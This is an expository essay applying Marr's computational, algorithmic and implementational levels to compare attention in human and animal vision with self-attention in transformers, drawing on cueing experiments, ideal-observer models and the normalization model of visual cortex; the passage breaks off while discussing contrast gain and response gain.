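# Marr's three levels of analysis and attention in brains and artificial networks

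## Marr's three levels and what a match between two systems requires

In psychology and neuroscience, attention is the selection of some information for further processing at the expense of the rest. In machine learning, it is an operation in which an artificial neural network combines information from many parts of its input, giving some parts more weight than others. This operation is the core of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It is unclear how much the two fields' uses of the word have in common. Lindsay (2020) reviewed both literatures in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* and described the relationship between them as "not always clear".

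Psychology has no agreed definition of attention that could settle the matter. William James wrote that everyone knows what attention is. Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *No one knows what attention is*, reply that the word has too many meanings to be one term, and that researchers use it both for the phenomena that need explaining and for the processes that are supposed to explain them. This second problem affects comparisons between brains and artificial networks, because a psychologist usually starts from an effect on behaviour and looks for the process behind it, while an engineer starts from a process, written as an equation. Asking whether the effect and the equation are the same therefore compares a phenomenon with a process.

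The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to keep the sorts apart. He proposed that a full explanation of any information-processing device covers three levels. Marr worked on vision at MIT and died in November 1980. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, credited him with most of the foundations of a new computational approach to vision. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, insisted that understanding how two eyes perceive depth requires understanding the problem that the neurons solve as well as the neurons themselves. Researchers now apply the three levels to language models too, as in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

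### The cash register

Marr introduces the levels with a cash register at a supermarket checkout. The top one, the computational level, covers what the device does and why. What it does is add. Addition takes a pair of numbers to a single number, (3, 4) to 7, and its properties hold however anyone writes the numbers down: order and grouping make no difference, zero has no effect, and every number has an inverse that cancels it. The why is a matter of shopping. A register that multiplied the prices would be useless, and Marr explains this by four rules that shoppers take for granted:

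- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect it either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr says it is a theorem that these conditions define addition, which is slightly too strong. A register that cubes each price, adds the cubes and takes the cube root of the sum would obey all four rules, but it would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item. Adding the rule that *n* items at one cent each cost *n* cents would make the conditions define addition, at least for prices in whole cents. The error doesn't undermine Marr's example, but it matters when comparing attention in two systems, because they can satisfy the same constraints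 and still compute different functions unless only one function satisfies them all.

The algorithmic level covers the representation and the procedure. A designer might choose Arabic numerals and the schoolroom method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9. Other numerals can represent the same numbers (thirty-seven is 37, or 100101 in binary, or XXXVII), but the choice affects which operations are easy. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Several procedures may work with the same representation, and one may be faster while another is more tolerant of errors in the data.

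The implementational level covers the physical parts. A cash register can be mechanical or electronic. A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying digits, may be using the same procedure as the wires and transistors in an electronic register. Marr also describes a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It plays tic-tac-toe by a standard unbeatable method that many people had programmed on ordinary machines. When physically different systems carry out the same function or procedure, philosophers call it multiple realization.

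### Levels of analysis and levels of organization

Marr's three levels are levels of analysis, meaning different kinds of question about one system. One can ask all three about a whole brain or about a single circuit in the retina. The word "level" can also suggest big things made of small things, with the brain near the top and molecules near the bottom. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, call those levels of organization and distinguish them from Marr's.

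The history of Marr's scheme partly explains why its levels are confused with scales of size. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that the scheme grew out of earlier work with Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system. That work distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and the animal's behaviour, which do look like levels of size. In discussions in the spring of 1976, Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, then set out four levels, including one for mechanisms (adders, multipliers, memories) between the algorithm and the hardware. Marr's later book *Vision* had three levels. Poggio has since proposed adding learning and evolution above them, though he concedes that any complete list is arbitrary.

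Marr's computational level, which he put in the place of behaviour, covers both what a system computes and why, but many readers keep only the "what". Bechtel and Shagrir illustrate the "why" with the neural integrator, a brainstem network in cats, monkeys and goldfish that helps to control horizontal eye movements. Its inputs code the eye's velocity and its outputs code the eye's position, so the function it computes is integration in the mathematical sense. It computes integration rather than, say, factorization because the distance an eye travels is the integral of its velocity, and a network that has to put the eye in the right place needs the same relation between its own signals. Here the "why" is a fact about eyes, and in general it lies in the system's environment, so an investigator who looks only inside the system will miss it.

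If the computational level contains only a mapping from inputs to outputs, two systems match at that level whenever they give the same outputs for the same inputs. If it also contains the reason why that mapping is the right one, the comparison must include each system's surroundings, and a match becomes harder to establish. Answering this report's question requires the stricter reading, because the surroundings of a monkey and of a language model have so little in common.

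### Two things called attention

In *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980) asked twelve volunteers to look at the centre of a screen and press a key as soon as they saw any letter appear 7 degrees to the left or right. On some trials an arrow first pointed to one side, and the letter appeared on that side 80% of the time. On others a plus sign gave no hint. The volunteers took 249 milliseconds on average when the letter appeared on the expected side, 266 after the plus sign, and 297 when it appeared on the other side. Telling them which letter to expect did not help. The experimenters had asked them to keep their eyes still, and in an earlier experiment with eye monitoring, Posner and other colleagues had found that the few movements people made did not change the result. Psychologists call this covert attention, which means favouring one place or feature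 without moving the eyes. The experiment is a cueing task, and 80% is its cue validity, the share of targets that appear where the cue points.

Now consider a language model partway through a text. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the architecture around an operation called self-attention. For each token the network scores how relevant the other tokens are, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to add up information from those tokens into a new vector. When the model generates text, each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. A layer runs several of these operations side by side, and each one is an attention head. Vaswani and colleagues show two heads in a translation model where the word "its"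 gives very concentrated weights, apparently linking the pronoun to whatever it refers to. (That part of the model had the whole sentence available, later words included.)

The person favours one side of a scene that is about to change, while the model weights text it has already taken in. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) points out that a transformer's context window holds past states, so self-attention somewhat resembles working memory, whereas top-down attention in the brain involves signals from higher regions that modulate sensory areas. How much this difference counts against a correspondence depends on which kind of correspondence is meant.

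### Three claims

The claim that a brain and a network correspond can mean that they solve the same problem, use the same procedure, or have matching parts. Evidence for one of these is mostly not evidence for another.

To show that two systems solve the same problem, one has to identify the function each computes and why it suits that system's situation, then show that both the functions and the reasons agree. The usual method is to work out the best possible solution and check whether behaviour follows it. For the person at the screen, an 80% cue plainly makes one side worth favouring, though researchers dispute whether limited capacity is part of the explanation. For a trained model, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend starting from the training objective, because people wrote it down. Most language models are first trained to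 predict the next token, which can affect how they perform on other tasks. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. The task an experimenter sets may therefore differ from the problem that shaped the system. The training objective also applies to the whole model, so it does not specify what self-attention, as one component, is for.

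Agreement between outputs cannot show that two systems use the same procedure, because there are often many ways to compute one function, as Zednik stresses in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*. Zednik takes a stricter test from the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, under which the variables in a model should correspond to components or activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables should correspond to its causal relations. To identify an algorithm, Marr favoured evidence from psychophysics, the measurement of how perception varies with the stimulus, because different algorithms fail in very different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information. Ku and colleagues extend this approach to language models, using systematic errors and similarity judgments as data. On this standard, two systems that share an attention procedure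 should fail in similar ways, and success at the same tasks is only weak evidence that they share one. Engineers can read every arithmetic step of a transformer directly, but what counts as the algorithm of a trained network remains contentious.

A claim about matching parts requires evidence from the brain's anatomy, synaptic physiology and recordings of neurons. The parts of an artificial network are less obvious. Ku and colleagues study artificial neurons and circuits at this level, using techniques such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces some of a network's internal activity and observes what changes. But Marr's definition concerns physical realization, and an artificial neuron is a number computed by a program that can run on different chips. Taken strictly, then, the parts of a transformer are transistors, and no one expects those to match cortex. I think most claims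 about matching parts are really claims that some neural circuit plays the role of some piece of the network. For example, *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) proposes a hypothetical mapping of transformer modules onto human language areas, which puts the attention heads of every layer in one area instead of arranging the layers as successive blocks.

"Physical" may be too coarse a description of Marr's lowest level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, splits that level into intrinsic causal structure, the functions of the organism, and the coupling between organism and environment. A circuit on a chip could in principle copy the causal structure of a piece of cortex without having a body to keep alive.

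### What a match leaves open

A match at one level does not imply a match at the level below. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gives the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and can be computed by different algorithms on different hardware. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical method.

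Marr's own research includes an example closer to the brain. To perceive depth, the visual system has to match items in the left eye's image with items in the right eye's and measure their disparity, or difference in position. Marr and Poggio derived two constraints from the physical world: each item gets at most one disparity, because a thing can be in only one place at a time, and disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because matter is cohesive. They wrote an algorithm that satisfied both constraints and recovered depth from patterns of random dots. Psychophysical evidence later persuaded them that the brain does not use this algorithm. In 1979 they published another that fitted the evidence better, but they kept the same computational theory. A transformer could likewise solve the same problem as visual cortex with a different algorithm.

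A mismatch at a lower level also doesn't rule out a match at a higher one. Marr considers the objection that brains are parallel and computers serial. He answers that this is a difference between algorithms, so it gives no reason to think a computer could not perform the same tasks.

Inferring a match at a higher level from a match at a lower one is only a little safer. If two systems run the same procedure on inputs and outputs that stand for the same things, they compute the same function, but they may do so for different reasons. A machine that totals votes adds just as a cash register does, but the four rules about shopping don't explain why it adds. Matching parts guarantee even less, because the same parts can do something else when arranged differently.

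Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful*, objects that separating the levels suits digital computers better than brains. Computer scientists can discuss the problem of sorting a list separately from the sorting algorithms and the hardware, but in a nervous system the connections may *be* the computation. Pillow adds that Marr's own theory of vision, which started from the computation, lost out to networks that learn from large datasets. This seems largely right as a criticism of Marr's advice on how to do research. It is weaker as a criticism of using the levels to sort claims, because saying that two systems share a function is different from saying that they share a circuit, however tightly biology couples the two.

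If the levels are tightly coupled, however, so that hardware narrows the choice of algorithm, then different hardware is some reason to expect different algorithms. Marr thought so too. He pointed out that biological wires are easy to make and grow in three dimensions, so a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as cells, while the flat circuits of the time were better suited to serial methods. Hardware also influenced the choice of self-attention. Vaswani and colleagues preferred it partly because it handles all positions in a sequence at once, while a recurrent network must go through them in order, so their model trained faster on graphics processors. Cortex might have arrived at the same procedure, but self-attention's speed on graphics processors is no reason to expect that it did.

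## What attention is for in people and animals

Comparing brains and networks at Marr's computational level requires knowing what attention does for people and animals, and why they need it. Researchers disagree about this. Some think attention rations limited processing capacity. Others think it selects what an animal is about to act on, makes an impossibly large search manageable, or weighs uncertain evidence by how likely that evidence is to matter. In Posner's cueing experiments, people responded faster on the side where a target was likely to appear. This result fits all four accounts, so choosing between them requires more detailed evidence.

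### Rationing a limited resource

The rationing account grew out of experiments on hearing, which the philosopher Wayne Wu recounts in an entry on attention in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2024). In 1953 Cherry played people two streams of speech through headphones, one to each ear, and asked them to repeat one stream aloud. They managed this but could report little about the other stream beyond basic features such as its pitch. In 1958 Broadbent proposed that the auditory system can process only so much at once, so a filter blocks the unattended stream early, before the system processes the meaning of the words.

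A year later Moray found that people sometimes noticed their own name in the stream they were ignoring, which a filter of that kind should have stopped. Deutsch and Deutsch responded in 1963 by moving the filter to the end. On their view, the system processes both streams fully and selects only when it makes a decision. That fits Moray's result but changes what the filter is for. Broadbent's filter protects the machinery that works out meaning. If that machinery handles every word, it needs no protection, and the limited capacity must come later, in deciding or responding.

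Lindsay states the account most generally, defining attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources", where the resource varies from case to case. For eye movements, the resource is clearly the fovea, the small central patch of the retina that resolves fine detail and can point at only one thing at a time. Lindsay infers that covert attention "is a limited resource" because people do worse when a target appears away from the cued place.

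In Lindsay's definition, attention controls a resource, but in the remark about cueing, attention is itself a resource. Wu thinks this ambiguity runs through the whole literature. Attention might use a resource without being that resource, just as a car uses gas without being gas. Experiments rarely distinguish the two possibilities, because performance drops either way when the resource runs short. Wu draws the same distinction for mechanisms. Attention might be a "spotlight" process that boosts some signals in the brain, or that process might only be how brains carry out attention. The difference matters for comparisons with machines, because a system without a particular mechanism in visual cortex can't attend if attention is that mechanism, but it could if the mechanism is only one way to implement attention.

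### Selecting something to respond to

Wu's own account starts from William James, who described attention as the mind taking hold of one thing to deal with it. For Wu, a subject attends by selecting something to guide a response. Selection alone is not enough, since the light-sensitive cells of the retina select certain wavelengths and nobody calls that attention. The general form is "subject S m-attends to T to respond R", where *m* is the mode of attention (visual, auditory, from memory), T is the target and R is the response. In Cherry's experiment, a listener auditorily attends to one stream to repeat it, and in Posner's, a viewer visually attends to a location to press a key.

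People can attend to something in memory as well as something in view. In a retro-cueing experiment, participants see an array of coloured circles, the array disappears, and then an arrow points to where one of the circles was. They are better at detecting a change in a circle's colour if the arrow pointed to that circle. The response can also be committing something to memory rather than making a movement.

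Wu uses this structure as a "substitute" for the computational theory in Marr's framework. A researcher picks a task that fits the structure, proposes algorithms to explain how people perform it, and looks for the brain activity that implements those algorithms. "Substitute" is apt because Marr's theory of the cash register gives a function, addition, and derives it from the rules of shopping, while Wu's structure describes a role with four blanks to fill in. The structure doesn't specify which target a subject ought to select, so two systems could both fit it and still select quite different targets.

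Wu uses the old fable of a donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay to explain why selection is necessary. The donkey starves unless something breaks the tie, such as an arbitrary decision or a ray of sun on one bale. It can see both bales well, but it can't walk to both at once. Wu adds that the bales also compete for processing in the donkey's brain, but the donkey would have to choose even if they did not.

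Wu's writings differ in how strongly they make the claim. *Does Anyone Know What Attention Is?*, an abstract for a talk, calls selection for the guidance of behaviour "the correct computational theory" and holds that every instance of attention is for guiding action. *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* argues only that selecting something to guide a response is sufficient for attending to it.

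The philosopher Denis Buehler has used the attentional blink to challenge even the weaker claim. When people watch a rapid sequence of items and try to report two of them, catching the first often makes them miss the second if it follows soon after. Joo and colleagues found in 2009 that people could still judge which of two groups of circles had the larger average size at a moment when they would normally miss a second item. Buehler concludes that they selected information for a report without attending to it. Wu replies that Joo and colleagues ruled out only focused attention, which they contrasted with attention spread over a whole display. Wu seems right about the study. But if any information that someone uses in a report counts as attended in some way, it is hard to imagine an experiment that could prove Wu wrong, and the principle starts to look like a definition.

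### Too many ways to group the input

Most researchers agree that attention exists because the senses take in too much. Tsotsos (2022), in *When We Study the Ability to Attend*, argues that they have misunderstood what there is too much of. The human retina has about 126 million light-sensitive cells, and the brain handles that number without apparent difficulty. Working out which parts of an image belong together is the hard part.

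Each pixel either belongs to a candidate group or doesn't, so an image of P pixels has 2<sup>P</sup> possible groups. Four pixels give 16. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a size long used in computer vision, gives a number with about 15,000 digits, which is too many groups for anything to check one at a time. If each pixel also carries M features, such as colour and depth, and any subset of them may matter, the count rises to 2<sup>PM</sup>.

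Tsotsos sees attention as a way of using knowledge of the task to shrink a search. He gives the example of someone looking for six stars that form a hexagon with equal sides. Among 1,000 stars there are about 1.4 quadrillion groups of six. If the searcher learns that the hexagon is at most 20 degrees wide, each star has only about 60 others near enough to matter, and the number of groups drops to about 50 billion, roughly 27,000 times fewer.

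Counting candidates isn't enough to show that a search is infeasible. In the same example, if the hexagon is regular, any two neighbouring corners determine the other four, except for which side of the line they lie on. A searcher who knows this can try pairs of stars instead of groups of six, which leaves about a million candidates even without a hint. Brute force fails when the number of possible groups is vast, but another method may still work. Tsotsos accepts that such sums are only illustrations. His argument depends on formal proofs that many problems in perception are intractable, meaning that no single method could solve every case optimally with the time and parts available in the physical world.

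This leads Tsotsos to add a "complexity level" to Marr's scheme. Marr's computational level included the logic of the strategy for solving a problem, but Tsotsos objects that a strategy is useless if no brain or machine could carry it out. The complexity level checks feasibility at all three of Marr's levels, rather than adding a fourth beneath them. The general problem of vision is infeasible, so a visual system has to divide it into easier cases, accept approximate answers in some of them, and work out which kind of case it faces.

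Tsotsos's limit applies to any physical system, whereas Broadbent's is a limit of one particular mechanism that a bigger brain might not have. Tsotsos also argues against a bottleneck in vision. The eyes deliver input at a steady rate, he says, so a bottleneck would either cause a backlog or need a second route to check the blocked input for danger.

The argument shows that vision needs shortcuts, but not that those shortcuts are attention. A fixed rule, such as grouping only neighbouring pixels of similar colour, would also greatly reduce the number of groups, and it would work the same way whatever the animal was looking for. Tsotsos answers that a system can use a hint only if it adjusts its processing to the task. This seems the stronger half of the case, and it identifies attention by its flexibility more than by the size of 2<sup>P</sup>.

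### Making the best use of a cue

A cue would help even an observer who had no shortage of resources and always processed every location equally well, as long as the evidence was noisy. Eckstein, Shimozaki and Abbey (2002), in *The footprints of visual attention in the Posner cueing paradigm*, calculated how much it would help. In their version of the task, the viewer sees two blurred spots and says whether one is brighter than usual. This is the case on half the trials, and on 80% of those the brighter spot is at the cued location. Their benchmark is an ideal observer, a calculation of the best performance possible given the available information.

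The observer receives one noisy response from each location; call them *c* (cued) and *u* (uncued). "Target present" covers two possibilities, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the noise at the two locations is independent, the probability of getting this pair of responses when a target is present is

0.8 × p(*c* | target) × p(*u* | noise) + 0.2 × p(*c* | noise) × p(*u* | target)

and the probability of getting the same pair when there is no target is

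p(*c* | noise) × p(*u* | noise).

Dividing the first by the second gives the overall strength of evidence for a target. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

0.8 × C + 0.2 × U

where C is the evidence ratio at the cued location, p(*c* | target) / p(*c* | noise), and U is the same ratio at the uncued one. A ratio of 4 means that the response is four times as probable with a target there as without one. A ratio of 1 means that it is uninformative.

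If the cued location gives a ratio of 4 and the uncued location a ratio of 1, the total is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. If the ratios are swapped, the total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, less than half as much for the same evidence. To be right as often as possible, the observer should answer "present" whenever the total exceeds 1, so it would do so in both cases. With fainter evidence, the answers can differ. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 give a total of 1.7 when the stronger evidence is at the cued location but 0.8 when it is at the uncued one, so the observer reports the first target and misses the second, although both looked equally bright. Over many trials, this produces a cueing benefit without any limited resource.

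Missing those targets is worthwhile because it allows more correct answers overall. In a simpler task, the target always appears, the observer only has to pick the side, and a target raises the response by an average of one standard deviation of the noise. An observer who ignores a cue that is correct 80% of the time will be right on 76% of trials, and one who always picks the cued side will be right on 80%. An observer who weights the evidence by the cue's validity will be right on 84%, which is the best possible score. That observer is right on 95% of trials when the cue is correct and 39% when it is wrong. This explains why the best strategy does poorly at the uncued location, and it is the kind of explanation Marr wanted from a computational theory.

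Eckstein, Mack and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking human visual attention*, show that in the pick-a-side task the observer can skip the multiplication and instead add a fixed bonus to the response from the cued side. If the observer knows how strong the target will be, this produces the same choices as the ideal observer. If the strength varies unpredictably, the best fixed bonus lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point across the range they simulated. Matching the ideal observer's choices therefore doesn't show which algorithm an observer uses.

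People could also get the same cueing benefit by seeing more clearly at the cued location. To test this, Eckstein and colleagues covered the display in random visual noise and averaged the noise from trials on which viewers reported a target that wasn't there. The average reveals the pattern of light that each viewer mistook for a target. If attention changes how well people see, the pattern should have a different shape at the cued location. If it only changes how much the evidence counts, the pattern should have the same shape at both locations but be fainter at the uncued one.

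Four people each did about 13,000 trials, and the second prediction held. The experimenters found no significant difference in shape. The small differences they measured would have produced cueing effects between −4 and +2 percentage points, while the actual effects were about 10 to 23 points. The weights they inferred for the cued location were 0.76, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88, around the ideal 0.8. They could also reject one simple limited-capacity model, in which people monitor a single location per trial and choose the cued one 80% of the time, because it predicted an effect of about 44 points.

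If cueing effects come from using information well, they might appear in animals with very different brains. Eckstein and colleagues tested this in 2013 on four students, two macaques and a colony of honeybees. The students and monkeys moved their eyes towards the brighter of two spots after a cue that was correct 75% of the time. The bees had learned that a box with paper of a certain colour contained sugar, and a black plastic bag beneath one of two boxes marked the right colour 80% of the time. All three species favoured the cued side, humans most and bees least, but all less than the ideal observer would. The evidence is weakest for the bees. The overall effect on where they circled and landed was significant, but the effect for any single pair of colours was not, and scent may have influenced which boxes they entered. Bees have no cortex, so if the effect in bees is real, it doesn't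 require one.

These results undercut Lindsay's argument for a limited resource, because people would do worse at uncued locations even without one. But they don't rule one out. In other experiments, a marker shown with or after the display tells people exactly which location to judge, and an earlier cue still helps them. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't explain this, because the marker already removes any uncertainty about location. Rosenholtz, in *Visual Attention in Crisis*, points out that people often do worse at two tasks together than at either one alone, whereas an ideal observer with unlimited capacity would do both equally well together or apart. The best evidence for a limited resource therefore comes from people doing two tasks at once rather than from cueing.

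### Is attention one thing?

Rosenholtz, a vision scientist, found the word "attention" so unhelpful that she banned her whole lab from using it for a year. One reason is that classic experiments on attention may have measured something else. People are slow to find a T among Ls, traditionally because they must attend to the letters one by one. Rosenholtz argues that the cause is peripheral vision, which seems to summarize cluttered regions statistically and so loses the details that distinguish a T from an L. Rosenholtz also sees no need to invoke attention when people favour a likely location, because if an ideal observer would do the same, there is no special mechanism to explain. She proposes that what is left to explain is a limit on how complex a task the visual system can perform at one time.

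Hommel and colleagues want to retire the term for a different reason. They think selectivity is a by-product of how brains evolved to control movement. They cite evidence that people preparing to grasp something get better at noticing an object of unusual size, and people preparing to point get better at noticing one in an unusual position. In their view, the planned action determines what is relevant, so no dedicated attention system is needed to do so.

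Krauzlis and colleagues argued in 2014 that attention is an effect rather than a cause. Rosenholtz describes some of the evidence. When a monkey attends to one of several items within the region a cortical neuron responds to, the neuron behaves almost as if the other items were absent. Many researchers took this change to be how the brain selects. The change persists when experimenters inactivate the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, yet the monkey acts as though its attention has failed. The change is therefore not sufficient for attentive behaviour, and may not cause it.

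Wu accepts much of this. In an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* (2024), a symposium on whether to keep the concept, Wu agrees that attention is not a neural mechanism, so it can't explain behaviour as a mechanism would and must itself be explained. The talk abstract mentioned above likewise calls it an effect rather than a cause. The sceptics conclude from the many unrelated mechanisms that there is no single thing called attention. Wu argues instead that the experiments share a structure (someone selects a target to respond to it), which different mechanisms can implement in different tasks, or in bees and people.

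Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns Marr's lower two levels, while Wu's unity is at the top level, so both can be right. But Wu's unity is very general. Following one voice, spotting a faint light and recalling a colour all fit "S m-attends to T to respond R", yet the best way to do one of them may be no guide to the others. Anyone comparing a brain with a machine would do better to name the task and the function than to ask whether both "attend". *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025), a commentary on Rosenholtz's article, defends the word on different grounds. It argues that attention has a good record in research as a loose concept, and that settling on one definition could lead the field astray.

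### What a machine would need

*What is attention?* (Yu, Krauzlis and colleagues, 2021) defines attention as a set of "evolved brain processes" that leads to effective selection of behaviour. Read literally, this excludes any artificial system, however it works. The other accounts leave open whether machines can have attention, but their tests for it differ greatly.

On the rationing account, a machine attends only if it has a limited resource that it can redirect as circumstances change. Weighting inputs unequally would not be enough if the machine had already processed all of them fully without any interfering with the others. Experimenters could test for interference by giving the machine two tasks at once, or they could increase the resource and see whether the machine becomes less selective.

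On Wu's account, a component of a machine that favours one input attends to it only if that preference helps to guide the machine's response. Wu's formula also includes a subject, S, who selects mentally, but it is unclear how demanding this requirement is. Wu credits bees with attention because they can respond selectively to a location, and many simple machines can do that too.

Tsotsos intends his account to cover machines as well as brains. On this account, a machine would have to narrow its search in different ways for different tasks. If it applied the same shortcut to every image, it would solve part of the problem of having too many groupings to search, but being told what to look for would not help it.

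The ideal observer gives the most exact test, because experimenters can vary the cue validity and measure how closely the machine's choices follow it. With two locations, the machine should treat both alike at 50% validity, weight the evidence four to one in favor of the cued location at 80%, and ignore the uncued location at 100%. A machine could pass this test without a limited resource or any component that its designers call attention.

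## How visual cortex selects: gain, competition and normalization

An ideal observer gives more weight to evidence from a likely location, but many procedures could apply that weight. To find out which one the brain uses, neuroscientists record from single neurons in monkeys doing attention tasks. Each neuron in visual cortex has a receptive field, the part of the visual field where a stimulus can make it fire. It responds best to certain features there, such as a vertical edge or upward motion. The monkey keeps its eyes still and the picture stays the same, so a change in firing reflects what the animal attends to rather than what reaches its retina.

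### What changes when a monkey attends

When the cue points into a neuron's receptive field, the neuron usually fires more. Lindsay puts the typical increase at 20–30%, with larger changes in areas further along the visual pathway. *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention*, a review covering several species by Xia, Chen and colleagues (2024), describes an extreme case in the floor of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the temporal lobe. Firing there changes about fourfold when the animal attends inside the receptive field rather than outside it. But in most of visual cortex, neurons still respond strongly to things the animal is ignoring.

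Attention also makes responses more reliable. A neuron's response to the same picture varies from trial to trial, and attention reduces this variation, including the part that neurons share. The shared part matters because averaging over many neurons removes independent noise but not shared noise. If every pair among 100 equally noisy neurons has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average is about eleven times what it would be with independent noise. Halving the correlation reduces this to about six times.

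Attention's effect on synchrony depends on the area, so more gamma synchrony is not a general sign of attention. In V4, a middle stage of the pathway for recognizing objects, attention makes neurons fire more synchronously at gamma frequencies (30 to 70 cycles per second), which may increase their influence on the areas they project to. *Attention Reduces Stimulus-Driven Gamma Frequency Oscillations and Spike Field Coherence in V1* reports a decrease in gamma synchrony in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, possibly because tightly focused attention weakens inhibition from the surrounding image.

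An animal can also attend to a feature, such as red or upward motion, without knowing where it will appear. Neurons that respond best to that feature then fire more, and neurons that respond best to very different features fire less. These changes occur across the whole visual field, so attention to one location can't explain them.

### Competition for a receptive field

In *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, Desimone and Duncan (1995) proposed biased competition as an alternative to the spotlight model of attention. In their account, objects compete for processing at many stages between the eye and the muscles, and attention emerges as those competitions resolve.

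In vision, objects compete for receptive fields. Near the centre of gaze, receptive fields are about 0.2 degrees across in V1, 3 in V4 and 25 in TE, an area near the end of the object pathway, so a TE neuron often has several objects in its field at once. If such a neuron added up colour signals, the same firing rate could result from one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones.

Some biases in the competition come from the image, such as the advantage of a lone red shape among green ones, and others come from the task. Desimone and Duncan attribute the task biases to an "attentional template", a short-term description of what the animal is looking for, which favours matching objects. The template can specify a location, a colour or a shape, so attending to a location is one case of selection by template.

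A 1985 experiment by Moran and Desimone supported this account. Monkeys judged a target at one location and ignored a distractor at another. When both were inside a V4 neuron's receptive field, the response depended mainly on the target, as though the field had shrunk around it. When one was outside the field, attention did not change the response. If attention worked like a spotlight, it would have enhanced the response to the target in both cases. Motter later found effects of attention with only one stimulus in the field, but the displays contained many distractors, so competition may extend beyond a single receptive field.

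Chelazzi and colleagues recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which includes TE, as the competition unfolded. They showed monkeys a picture, waited, and then showed it again next to another picture. The monkeys had to move their eyes to the picture they had seen before. At first, neurons responded to their preferred picture whether or not it was the target. Within 200 milliseconds, their response dropped if the other picture was the target. During the wait, neurons that preferred the target had already fired more than the others, which could be a trace of the template.

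After an injury to one hemisphere of the brain, some people overlook things on the opposite side, and the problem can get worse when something else appears on the unaffected side. This suggests a disadvantage in competition more than a complete inability to process the affected side.

### The normalization model step by step

Biased competition predicts which response should win but not by how much. In *The Normalization Model of Attention*, Reynolds and Heeger (2009) provided a way to calculate this. They built on divisive normalization, which models of V1 had used since the early 1990s to explain effects unrelated to attention. For example, a neuron that responds to vertical stripes responds less when horizontal stripes cover the same area, even if horizontal stripes alone don't excite it. Dividing each neuron's drive by the pooled drive of many neurons produces this effect, because the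 horizontal stripes increase the pooled drive.

The model adds attention in four steps:

1. Calculate the stimulus drive, E, for each neuron. This is how strongly the image would excite the neuron if there were no suppression or attention.
2. Multiply E by the attention field, A. In the simplest case, A is above 1 for neurons that represent the attended places or features and 1 for all the others.
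3. Pool A × E over neurons with a wide range of preferred positions and features. This gives the suppressive drive.
4. Divide A × E by the suppressive drive plus a constant, σ. The firing rate is proportional to the amount by which the result exceeds a threshold.

Leaving out the threshold, the response is

R = AE / (pooled AE + σ).

Suppose that two stimuli each produce a drive of 10 in the neurons tuned to them, that all these neurons share a pool, and that σ is 1. Treat each group as one neuron and let the pool be a simple sum. Without attention, each response is 10 / (10 + 10 + 1) = 0.48. If the animal attends to the first stimulus and A is 2 there, the responses become

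20 / (20 + 10 + 1) = 0.65 and 10 / (20 + 10 + 1) = 0.32.

The attended response rises by 35% and the other falls by 32%, although the second stimulus still produces a drive of 10 and its own A is still 1. It loses because the first stimulus now adds more to the pool. The two responses total 0.95 before and 0.97 after, so attention mostly redistributes activity, somewhat as softmax does in a transformer. If the second stimulus is absent, attention raises the first response only from 0.91 to 0.95. This is close to what Moran and Desimone found when only one stimulus was in the receptive field. (Reynolds and Heeger average over the pool instead of summing, which changes the numbers but not the pattern.)

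The order of the steps matters. Boynton's 2005 model applies the gain after the division, which in the example would double the attended response to 0.95 and leave the other at 0.48. To produce suppression, such a model needs gains below 1 for whatever the animal ignores, whereas in Reynolds and Heeger's model the division alone produces it.

*A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* describes an alternative normalization model for a neuron with two stimuli in its receptive field. Each stimulus provides a direct input and a separate normalization signal that depends on the stimulus's contrast. The neuron's response is an average of the direct inputs, weighted by the normalization signals.

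### Contrast gain and response gain

Experiments had given conflicting results about how attention changes a neuron's response. In some, attention seemed to act like an increase in the stimulus's contrast, which greatly changes the response to faint stimuli but has almost no effect once the response has levelled off. This is called contrast gain. In others, attention seemed to multiply the response by the same factor at every contrast, which is called response gain. Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone found mostly contrast gain in V4 in 2000. Williford and Maunsell found something in between in 2006, also in V4, with attention raising firing by about 80% at low contrast and 20% at high contrast.

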